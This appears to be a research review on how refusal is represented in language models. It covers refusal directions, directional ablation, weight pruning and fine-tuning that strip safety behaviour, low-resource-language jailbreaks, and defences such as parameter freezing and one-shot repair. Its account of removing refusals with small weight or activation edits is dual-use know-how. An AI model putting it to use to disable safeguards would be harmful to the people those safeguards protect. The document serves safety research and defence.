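Many layers of a network can contribute to a single refusal direction. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds one unit along that direction. Removing the component once, after layer 10, takes away 10 units, but the later layers then add 22 more. Arditi and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the direction at every layer. Their result shows that a single direction matters throughout the network, but not how many layers write to it.

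The directions in different layers seem to be largely versions of the same signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several difference-of-means directions, taken from different layers, worked no better than removing one. Pan and colleagues found that, in most layers, the dominant direction came mainly from the dominant direction one layer earlier. After about layer 15, predictions of refusal from the activations became more confident but no more accurate.

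There is also some evidence of true backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prakash and colleagues found what they call "hydra" features, which take part in refusal but stay inactive unless someone suppresses earlier features. An experiment that removes one feature at a time from an otherwise normal model could overlook them. They would also help explain why Lee and colleagues could restore refusal at one depth after an ordinary attack and at a different depth after an attack that left the early layers frozen, though Lee and colleagues did not test for such features.

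### Removing several related directions

The best evidence that one direction is sometimes too few comes from *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025). It compares removing one difference-of-means direction with removing two to seven related directions, each running from the average harmless activation to a different part of the region that harmful requests occupy. On all eight models tested, removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one.

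Removing several directions instead of one raised the attack success rate from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B. On all four Qwen models the gain was less than 20 percentage points, because removing one direction already worked well.

These figures combine the effect of removing more directions with the effect of choosing them better. Piras and colleagues searched for the combination of two or more directions that worked best on a separate set of harmful requests, but they did not run the same search for a single direction, which would have been the fairest comparison.

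Their test of Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised direction partly fills this gap. On Gemma 2 9B, removing that one direction gave a rate of 92%, four points below the rate for removing several. Using a better single direction therefore eliminated most of the apparent need for more directions on that model. But the optimised direction reached only 32% on Llama 3 8B, and on Llama 2 7B it reached 1%, compared with 59% for several. Either these two models require removing more than one direction, or none of the single directions tested was the right one.

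Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Arditi and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with one direction removed, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce this figure and got 0%. The results also differ for unmodified models. Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 9.5% of requests in the first paper and 45.6% in the second, although both used the HarmBench requests and the models' default system prompts.

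Piras and colleagues argue that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, which several related directions describe better than one. On Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations from 8.82 to 2.18. The harmful activations also became much less spread out, which is consistent with the extra directions removing differences among harmful requests that a single average doesn't capture.

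Defenders would not gain much protection if attackers had to remove several directions instead of one. Seven directions are less than 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. Removing refusal from a model like this might take more than one direction, but it would still take only a small edit.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as lacking information or being unable to do what is asked. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and over-refusal (refusing a harmless request).

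On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for the categories about missing information or ability. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that the categories correspond to distinct directions.

A cosine of about 0.5 is hard to interpret because nearly all the directions start from the same kind of average, taken over harmless requests. If the average activations for harmless requests and for two kinds of refused request were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless corner would then meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of exactly 0.5. Two categories could therefore show this much similarity without sharing any specific refusal signal. The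 same caution applies to the alignment between Piras and colleagues' directions, which all start from one harmless average.

Experiments that change the model's behaviour are more informative. Joad and colleagues first steered the models by adding each direction to the activations while the model was answering. They used 100 requests that the models should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. On Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% for the requests it should refuse and 93–100% for the harmless ones.

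These end points are weak evidence by themselves, because any intervention strong enough to make a model refuse everything will score 100% on both measures. The results at lower strengths are better evidence. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, both rates rose together for every direction, although some of the categories unrelated to safety took longer to reach their maximum. Weaker effects followed the same pattern. For example, the direction for incomplete questions gave Qwen 7B a refusal rate of 50% and an over-refusal rate of 47%. None of the directions made a model much better at refusing only the requests it should.

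The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and steering along the one for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. Directions from some of the safety categories produced moral judgments and professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection. A small core of features was active in all 11 categories, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. In this account, the core controls whether the model refuses and the other features influence the wording. The publicly available autoencoders covered only some layers and two of the three models.

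Steering shows how to cause refusal, but not how many directions someone has to remove to stop it, which Joad and colleagues tested separately. Removing the direction for a single category reversed at most 14% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals on a set of requests from all categories, and at most 39% of Llama 3 8B's. On Qwen 7B, the figure ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the category. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% of refusals on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen.

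The formula for the surviving signal suggests why the mixed direction did so much better. In an example where all 11 directions have cosines of 0.5 with one another, removing one leaves 75% of the signal along each of the others. The average of all 11 has a cosine of 0.74 with each, so removing it leaves only 45% of the signal along each. If refusal needs 60% of the usual signal, removing the average stops refusal in all 11 categories, whereas removing one category's direction stops it only in that category.

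Refusal had several directions here, but removing a single direction was enough to stop refusals for most requests. The remaining 13% to 30% of refusals may depend on other components. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained in some other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their combined test, in which removing the direction from a general safety category reversed only 2% of Gemma's refusals, so it is still uncertain how sharply the categories divide.

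Other work suggests that safety refusals are simpler than refusals in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that over-refusals need substantially more directions to account for 80% of the variation in activations than refusals of harmful requests, which vary more along a single leading direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. For refusals outside the safety setting, even five did not capture the full range of behaviour that steering could produce.

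The number of refusal directions a study finds therefore depends partly on which refusals it counts. A study that includes incomplete questions and over-refusals will tend to find more directions than a study of harmful requests alone, and the extra directions may not help prevent harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues were unsure whether their direction represented harm or refusal, because the models refused the same instructions that were harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying cases where models mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

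They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which differ because chat software adds formatting tokens after the request. At the end of the request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from tokens after the request, which suggests that they had found something closer to refusal than to harm.

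*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also describes a causal test. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not, even though it made the models refuse harmless requests when the question was absent.

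This is evidence that refusal can be separated from a model's ability to recognise harm, as well as from its general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector they built from that signal caught 75% of one type of jailbreak on a Qwen 2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model. Lee and colleagues' classifiers give a reason for caution, because their original cut-offs often failed after an attack.

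Harm signals also varied more between risk categories than refusal signals did. Several harm signals could therefore feed one shared refusal signal, as in Pan and colleagues' chain. If so, an attacker could stop refusals by removing only the shared signal, because it comes after the harm signals.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that the connection between the two signals can fail without any change to the weights. They translated harmful requests into 17 languages other than English and grouped all 18 by how much training data exists for them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate was about 8% for the languages with the most data and over 70% for the two groups with the least.

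In all but the lowest group, a simple classifier could still use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet many of the harmful requests did not move the activations far enough along the refusal direction to produce a refusal. In the lowest group, the harm signal itself was weaker, and for Yoruba and Zulu it nearly vanished in the late layers.

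The refusal direction was still intact in these models, so preserving it is not enough to prevent harmful answers. The model also has to activate it in response to a harmful request. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen this response by fine-tuning models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both while reading the prompt and while writing the answer.

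## Whether the weights that carry safety can be separated from the rest

A refusal direction describes what a model computes while it reads a prompt. To protect refusals during fine-tuning, a developer also needs to know which weights produce that direction and what else those weights do. If some weights served only safety, the developer could protect them without limiting what a customer can teach the model.

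Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the weights that carry safety can be separated from the rest. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues isolated a small share of a model's weights whose removal stopped most refusals but left much of its general ability intact. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no set of directions that carried only safety.

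### Subtracting general ability from safety

In 2024, Wei and colleagues studied two chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They started from the problem that many of the weights that matter for refusals also matter for all text. To refuse a request for help with fraud, for example, a model has to interpret the request, identify fraud as illegal and write a grammatical reply.

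"Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications" scores every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The paper then selects the weights that score highest on refusals and leaves out any that also score high on ordinary answers.

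Suppose weight A scores 9 for safety and 9 for general ability, B scores 8 and 1, and C scores 1 and 9. The top two for safety are A and B, and the top two for general ability are A and C. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves only B.

This step removes a large part of the safety list. In one typical case, about half of the weights that ranked highest for safety also ranked highest for general ability, roughly ten times the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was smaller in the MLPs than in the attention parts.

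The second version of the method works with output directions, which Wei and colleagues call ranks, instead of single weights. For each weight matrix, they found the directions along which it writes most strongly during refusals, and those along which it writes most strongly during ordinary answers. If Πˢ and Πᵘ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the part they removed from the matrix W is

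ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

The product ΠˢW is the part of W whose output lies along the main safety directions. Multiplying it by (I − Πᵘ) removes any component along the main directions for ordinary answers, so removing ΔW can't change the matrix's output along those directions. For example, if the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for ordinary answers is (1, 0), the edit changes the output only along (0, 1). With a single safety direction and without the factor (I − Πᵘ), the formula would be the same as directional ablation, except that each matrix would have its own direction.

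On the 7-billion-weight model, removing 2.4% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0% to 92% and lowered average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading from 58% to 51%. Removing at most six of the 4,096 output directions in each matrix instead raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without it, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the strongest safety direction from each matrix lowered it to 38%. Three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so random guessing would score about 37.5%. These models had therefore lost all the ability the tests measure.

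By the same measure, the fall from 58% to 51% removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. That is a larger loss than the "mild" one Wei and colleagues describe, so the evidence for separation is stronger for output directions than for single weights. They also judged success by searching for stock refusal phrases, which can count nonsense as a success, but this matters less for the output directions, where the model stayed accurate.

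The paper's best-known figures, about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks, match the upper limits that Wei and colleagues set on the size of their edits, and don't measure where a safety region ends. Smaller edits also did damage, though it was less visible. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to defeat refusals, had no effect on the original 13-billion-weight model. After about 0.5% of its weights were removed, the suffixes succeeded 84% of the time, while plain harmful requests succeeded only 13%.

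Wei and colleagues also tried to locate safety by looking for parts of the model that distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that attention is divided into, carried enough information for a simple classifier to tell the two apart with over 95% accuracy. For the same loss of general ability, removing the best of these heads damaged refusals less than the subtraction did. A part of the network can therefore contain information about harm without being critical to refusal.

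These results show that refusal in Llama 2 could be removed and, to a fair degree, separated from general ability. They come from one family of models and 100 test requests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models with other training might behave differently.

### Freezing the weights that matter most for safety

If fine-tuning destroys refusals by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-weight model. They ranked its weights by importance for safety, froze the highest-ranked ones, and trained the rest on harmless instructions and answers. The table gives the attack success rate after this training.

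| Share of all weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model prevented only five more harmful answers out of 100. It helped more with 10 examples, cutting the attack success rate from 53% to 23%, but a model that had refused every harmful request still complied with almost a quarter of them.

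The percentages are shares of all the model's weights, not of the 3% that the subtraction isolated. In the best removal results, the isolated weights all came from the top tenth of the safety ranking. If Wei and colleagues used the same ranking for both experiments, even the smallest frozen set included those weights. Freezing that set changed the attack success rate by at most one request in either direction.

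Even the improvement with 10 examples is hard to interpret, because freezing any two thirds of a model's weights may make it learn less from 10 examples. Freezing an equally large random set would have tested this, but Wei and colleagues did not report such a comparison, or how well the partly frozen models learned from the new data.

Later tests of freezing parameters have had mixed results. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poppi and colleagues in which freezing safety-related parameters did not ensure safety, and another by Li and colleagues in which freezing a group of "safety layers" preserved it.

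*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) extends freezing to ranks, which Wei and colleagues had considered difficult. The method splits each matrix into components ordered by their importance for harmful inputs, freezes the leading ones and trains the rest. Training could still rotate the unfrozen components until they write along the same directions as the frozen ones and cancel them, so the method also constrains the training.

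### The alternative-pathways hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways from a harmful request to a compliant answer, bypassing the old safety mechanism. They argue that new pathways can easily do this because the mechanism occupies so few weights.

They took the idea from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of toxicity in the small model GPT-2. As they summarise it, preference training left GPT-2 able to write toxic text but taught it to bypass the regions that produce such text. By the same process, harmless training in the freezing experiment would have taught the model to bypass the weights that carry safety.

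The freezing test fits this hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Training may instead have changed weights that already contributed to refusal but ranked too low to be frozen. It may also have changed the inputs to the frozen weights. A frozen matrix W still computes Wx, but if training changes the earlier layers and so alters x, the old mechanism may never switch on, even though training has created no new route.

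Researchers would have to look inside the fine-tuned model to tell these explanations apart. They could run a harmful request through both the fine-tuned and original models and check whether the frozen weights still produce the same output. If they do, and the fine-tuned model complies anyway, something later in the network must be overriding that output. Researchers could then reset small groups of the changed weights to their original values to find which ones restore refusal, and copy the same changes into the original model to see whether they alone remove it. A new pathway would be a convincing explanation if the changes to a small group of weights passed both tests and those weights had played little part in refusals before fine-tuning.

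Lee and colleagues provide part of this evidence. When they froze the early layers, the damage moved to later ones. But they swapped all of a layer's activations at once, which doesn't identify the weights responsible or show whether those weights form a new pathway.

### Repairing refusals with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that one example is enough to repair a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning. They damaged several models this way, then trained each on a single refusal of a request to bypass security checks. If the damage were scattered over many unrelated directions, repairing it should have taken many examples.

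The repair worked on every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the single refusal lowered it to 0%. For Mistral 7B, the rate went from 23.6% to 98.5%, then down to 16.4%. Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, also recovered fully, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least 10 examples.

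The repaired models kept the skills they had learned in fine-tuning. Llama, for example, still scored 84.9% on school mathematics. But some models refused more often than they had at the start, and a mathematics test doesn't measure whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Example refusals greatly lowered the rate even when their subject had little to do with most of the test requests. On Llama 2 7B, a refusal to help with malware lowered it from 95.2% to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%. The most general refusals lowered it to zero.

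Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to a gradient concentrated in a few directions. They applied singular value decomposition to the gradient of each weight matrix and found that the top 20 directions, out of several thousand, accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared length, depending on the model. Moving a damaged model along only these directions was enough to restore refusals. Moving it too far made it refuse harmless requests and perform worse on its task.

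They also compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from their whole set of safety examples. They measured how much the gradients' output directions overlapped, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Across three such refusals and four models, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, so a single example pushes the weights along nearly the same output directions as the full set.

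This is good evidence that the repair is simple, but weaker evidence that safety has a subspace of its own. Each token adds one rank-one piece to a matrix's gradient, so a training text of 40 tokens gives a gradient of rank 40 at most, whatever its content. Refusals also tend to open with the same few words, which would make their gradients similar. Zhang and colleagues do not report the same measurements for ordinary tasks, so we can't tell whether safety gradients are unusually concentrated or whether they share their directions with everything else the model learns. They state that the repair directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients but give no figures.

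The speed of the repair suggests that harmful fine-tuning leaves intact much of what the model uses to refuse. A model that had lost its ability to recognise harm could hardly relearn it for fraud, violence and malware from one sentence about security checks. The quick repair is easier to explain if the fine-tuning mainly cut the link between recognising harm and refusing, and Zhao and colleagues' finding of a surviving harmfulness signal also suggests this.

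### A low-rank subspace for repair

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method of the same name, which assumes that safety occupies a low-rank subspace. The method needs no further training of the customer's model. It starts with a "safety vector", the difference between the weights of a safe model and those of a copy that harmful fine-tuning has made unsafe. Adding this vector to a customer's damaged model should restore refusals, but the vector also contains changes that weaken other abilities.

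LSSF therefore filters the safety vector first. It runs the safe model on harmful requests and the model's own refusals, and finds the main output directions of each weight matrix, much as Wei and colleagues did. If P is the projection onto those directions and δ is the safety vector, the repair adds a multiple of Pδ to the damaged model, leaving out the parts of δ that lie along other directions. In one test, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to sort questions by topic refused 4% of one set of harmful requests. Adding Pδ raised this to 100% and kept the sorting accuracy at 64%. An older method that adds the unfiltered vector raised refusals to only 33% and reduced accuracy to 25%.

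The best evidence for separation comes from a further experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks. The training raised the model's refusal rate from 87% to 98% but cut its score on a test of following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the filtered part of this change to the original model, the refusal rate still rose to 98%, while the instruction-following score stayed about the same, at 81.9.

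Unlike Wei and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues never subtracted the directions used for general ability. They offer a proof that their subspace excludes harmful side effects, but they assume that whatever suppresses general ability has no effect on safety, which is close to what they wanted to show. Their evidence for separation therefore comes from the test scores.

These scores are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that removing even the strongest safety direction destroyed general ability, because the two edits differ in size. Wei and colleagues deleted everything a matrix wrote along that direction, including what the model needs for ordinary text. LSSF makes only a modest change along such directions and leaves the rest of the output alone, so general ability can survive even if it depends on those directions.

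It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right directions. Projecting a safety vector onto any smaller subspace shrinks it, and shrinking it would also reduce the side effects. Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with a method that drops random entries of the vector and scales up the others, which left the instruction score at only 45.9. They did not report a comparison with a random subspace of the same dimension. The subspace is also not always small, since some matrices kept more than 30% of their ranks at one of their settings.

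### Four experiments that found no separate subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues compared their candidate subspaces with random ones. They studied three Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama models, with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the weights of the base model, which had only been pre-trained, from those of the finished chat model. Several defences use this difference as an estimate of what safety training changed. The team applied singular value decomposition to the difference and took the top k output directions as the supposed safety subspace. Let P_k be the projection onto that subspace.

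They also trained versions of two base models on safe answers only, to obtain a difference that reflected safety more directly. This only partly worked, as scores on the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale fell only from 4.13 to 3.41 for one model and from 4.27 to 3.54 for the other.

#### How much of an update lies in the subspace

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each chat model once on mathematics and once on harmful answers. To see how much of each update Δ lay in the supposed safety subspace, they computed the energy ratio

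E_k(Δ) = ‖P_kΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. For instance, if an update writes along (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the projection is (3, 0) and the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. For a random subspace with k of d dimensions, the ratio is k/d on average.

Harmful updates did not have a higher ratio than mathematical ones, as they should have if the subspace were specific to safety. For both kinds of update, the ratio grew in proportion to the size of the subspace, and random subspaces gave the same values.

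The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, added it back to the chat model, and measured mathematical accuracy or the average harmful score on the 1-to-5 scale. On Llama 2 7B, the full harmful update raised the score from 1.74 to 3.41. The part along the top half of the directions raised it to 2.61, but the part along a randomly chosen half raised it only to 2.09. The next table shows their results for all five models, converted to shares of the full update's effect.

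| Model | Harm, top half | Harm, random half | Mathematics, top half | Mathematics, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49% | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 28% | 29% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 21% | 60% | 50% |

The top directions strengthened both harmful behaviour and mathematical ability in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that they are not specific to safety.

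The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. In four of the five models, choosing the top directions increased harm more than it increased mathematical skill, so the subspace may have some connection to safety. The difference is uncertain because the gains in accuracy were small and rounded to the nearest percentage point. On Qwen 2.5 7B, one point of accuracy is 14% of the full effect.

#### Removing the subspace from a contaminated update

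The second experiment was closer to what a defender would do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mathematics dataset with harmful examples added. On Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harmful score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update inside the supposed safety subspace, leaving (I − P_k)Δ, hoping to reduce harm without lowering accuracy.

Removing directions lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more sharply than removing random ones did, but lowered harmfulness at a similar rate, so a defender would have done slightly better by choosing directions at random.

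The paper's detailed figures seem to come from the reverse operation, which keeps only the part of the update inside the subspace, but they agree with the general finding. On Qwen 2.5 3B, keeping the part along the top half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmful score of 1.69, compared with 64% and 1.62 for a random half.

Ponkshe and colleagues also checked that the projections had not simply damaged the models. MMLU scores stayed within about one percentage point on the two models they tested, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 6% or less.

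#### How far different updates overlap

The first two experiments tested particular subspaces, and some other subspace might still be specific to safety. In their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. If safety had its own region of weight space, training that adds safety and training that removes it should both change that region, so their updates should overlap more with each other than with updates from training on mathematics.

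For each update, they took the smallest set of top output directions that held a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions each, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Each entry of Q₁ᵀQ₂ is the cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. The formula gives 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula for their gradients.

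The overlap value means little without its chance level, the average overlap of two random subspaces, which is the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the number of dimensions. The floor of a room and one of its walls share one direction and differ in the other, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below the average of 2/3 for two random planes in three dimensions. For two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average is 0.024, so an overlap of 0.5 would be far above chance.

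Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But the updates from the original safety training and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. Harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most, except in the models trained only on safe answers, where the safety and mathematical updates did. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight experiments on a model whose safety training used preference pairs and found the same patterns.

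The harmful and mathematical updates may be alike partly because of how they were produced, regardless of their content. Both were short training runs from the same chat model, whereas the original safety training was much longer and started from the base model. This doesn't explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers.

The measure also considers only the directions an update writes along. As the two-by-two example showed, two updates can write along the same direction and still respond to entirely different inputs. Safety could therefore be separate on the input side even if it is mixed with everything else on the output side. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its defence on the input side, by projecting updates so that they don't change a layer's output for harmful prompts.

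#### Activations for harmful and harmless prompts

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the overlap measure to activations. They gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts of the same size, and compared the directions along which the activations had the most energy. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems, and in some cases they overlapped less.

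Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to separate even when the top directions of their activations overlap completely. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts are (100, 1) and (−100, 1), and those for harmless prompts are (100, −1) and (−100, −1). The first axis holds 99.99% of the energy in both groups, so their top directions coincide and the overlap is 1. But the sign of the second number separates the groups perfectly. Wei and colleagues found this kind of signal in Llama 2 using classifiers trained on attention heads.

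*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of moderation models, multiplies the difference between the average harmful and average benign activations by five before extracting the top directions. These directions therefore reflect what distinguishes the two groups more than what they share.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model, but they regard this as local control. They object to the stronger claim that one stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else. Their fourth experiment is consistent with this position but adds little support for it.

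### Whether the two sides conflict

The findings disagree less than the papers' conclusions do, because the researchers built their subspaces in different ways and tested them differently.

| Study | Source of the directions | Did it subtract general ability? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The model's outputs during refusals | Yes | Remove what the model already writes along them. |
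| Zhang and colleagues | Gradients from refusals | No | Move a damaged model along them. |
| Zhou and colleagues | The model's outputs during refusals | No | Add the part of a safety vector that lies along them. |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | The difference between chat and base models | No | Keep or remove the part of a new update that lies along them. |

The weights of a chat model differ from those of its base model by far more than safety, because the same training also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and format its answers. Suppose this training changes the weights by 10 units along a general direction g and 1 unit along a refusal direction s. Energy is the square of these amounts, so g has 100 and s has 1, about 1% of the total. The top direction is therefore g, and filtering along it would affect everything the model learns and leave s untouched. A larger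 subspace would eventually include s, but it would also include many directions that other skills depend on.

Before the subtraction, Wei and colleagues had the same result as Ponkshe and colleagues, since the directions most important for refusal were also vital for general ability. Both studies therefore support the claim that refusal and general ability share the strongest directions. Wei and colleagues also claim that a small remainder is specific to refusal, but Ponkshe and colleagues never tested such a remainder.

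Other ways of choosing directions give other subspaces. Springer and colleagues select directions by their curvature in the Fisher matrix. *AsFT* (2025) also starts from the difference between a model with safety training and one without, but treats it as a single direction in weight space. It reports that harmful updates are mainly orthogonal to that direction, and concludes that the direction carries safety information. Since most updates are nearly orthogonal to it, this conclusion depends on how harmful updates compare with harmless and random ones.

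The tests also measure different properties of a subspace. Wei and colleagues deleted part of a finished model, which shows which weights its existing refusals depend on. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the weight changes made by new training, which shows the directions in which a model can learn harmful behaviour. Both results could hold if refusals depend on a few directions but training can teach compliance along many others, which would also fit the freezing test.

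Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces from two kinds of weight difference, along with random controls, on models with at most 7 billion weights. They found no separate subspace for safety among these, but one could still exist elsewhere. Their claim that the results "establish" that safety is not linearly separable is therefore much too strong. The results do count heavily against defences that treat the top directions of such a difference as safety, because the experiments tested that assumption directly.

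Researchers could test this more decisively by building a subspace with Wei and colleagues' subtraction, removing it from a contaminated update, and comparing the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. If harmfulness fell much further than accuracy, some of what the model learned from the harmful examples would be separable. If both fell together again, the subtraction would have found weights needed for refusal, but not the weights that training changes to make a model comply.

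## How harmless fine-tuning drifts into safety-sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused every harmful test request until training on 100 ordinary instruction examples raised its attack success rate to 85.7%. Refusal can be especially sensitive to some weight directions, even if those directions also carry general ability. If there were only a few such directions, we would expect harmless training to affect refusal rarely, because the weights can move in billions of other directions.

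That training also cut the model's MMLU score from 66% to 52%. The result of a milder run is harder to explain. Training the standard chat model on 5,000 examples with LoRA raised the success rate of attacks against it from 6.2% to 44.8%, but lowered its MMLU score by only about three points.

Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers training into the safety-sensitive directions. In their account, the weights can start out moving at right angles to those directions and still turn towards them.

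### The Fisher matrix and the random-update estimate

For a prompt and an answer, let s be the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of the entries of s over many prompts and the model's own answers:

F = E[ssᵀ]

The eigenvectors of F are orthogonal directions in weight space. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the model's answers change when the weights move in that direction. Springer and colleagues define the sensitivity subspace, M, as the span of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues.

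They define damage, Δu, as the average fall in the log-probability of ideal answers to prompts that test a skill such as refusing. For a small weight change Δθ,

Δu ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Moving 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 200 causes damage of ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1. If the eigenvalue is 0.02, the same move causes damage of only 0.0001.

In a model with n weights, an update of length η in a random direction has, on average, a share d/n of its squared length in M. Its average damage is η²/(2n) times the sum of the eigenvalues. With eight billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the share is one eight-millionth. If each of those directions has an eigenvalue of 200 and the rest have eigenvalues of zero, a random update of length 1 does about 0.00001 damage on average, while an update of the same length along a single sensitive direction does 100.

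This estimate assumes that updates are random and that F stays the same throughout training. Springer and colleagues reject both assumptions, because fine-tuning follows the gradient of a particular task and F depends on the current weights.

### How a path can bend towards the sensitive subspace

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, and let t be training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size. If g has a component of size c in M, first-order drift moves the weights a distance of about ct into M, and the damage grows with t².

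If g has no component in M, the next term in the expansion of the path matters:

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

The matrix ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The term −tg is the straight path that training would follow if the gradient never changed, and (∇g)g is the acceleration of the actual path. This acceleration can point into M even when g does not.

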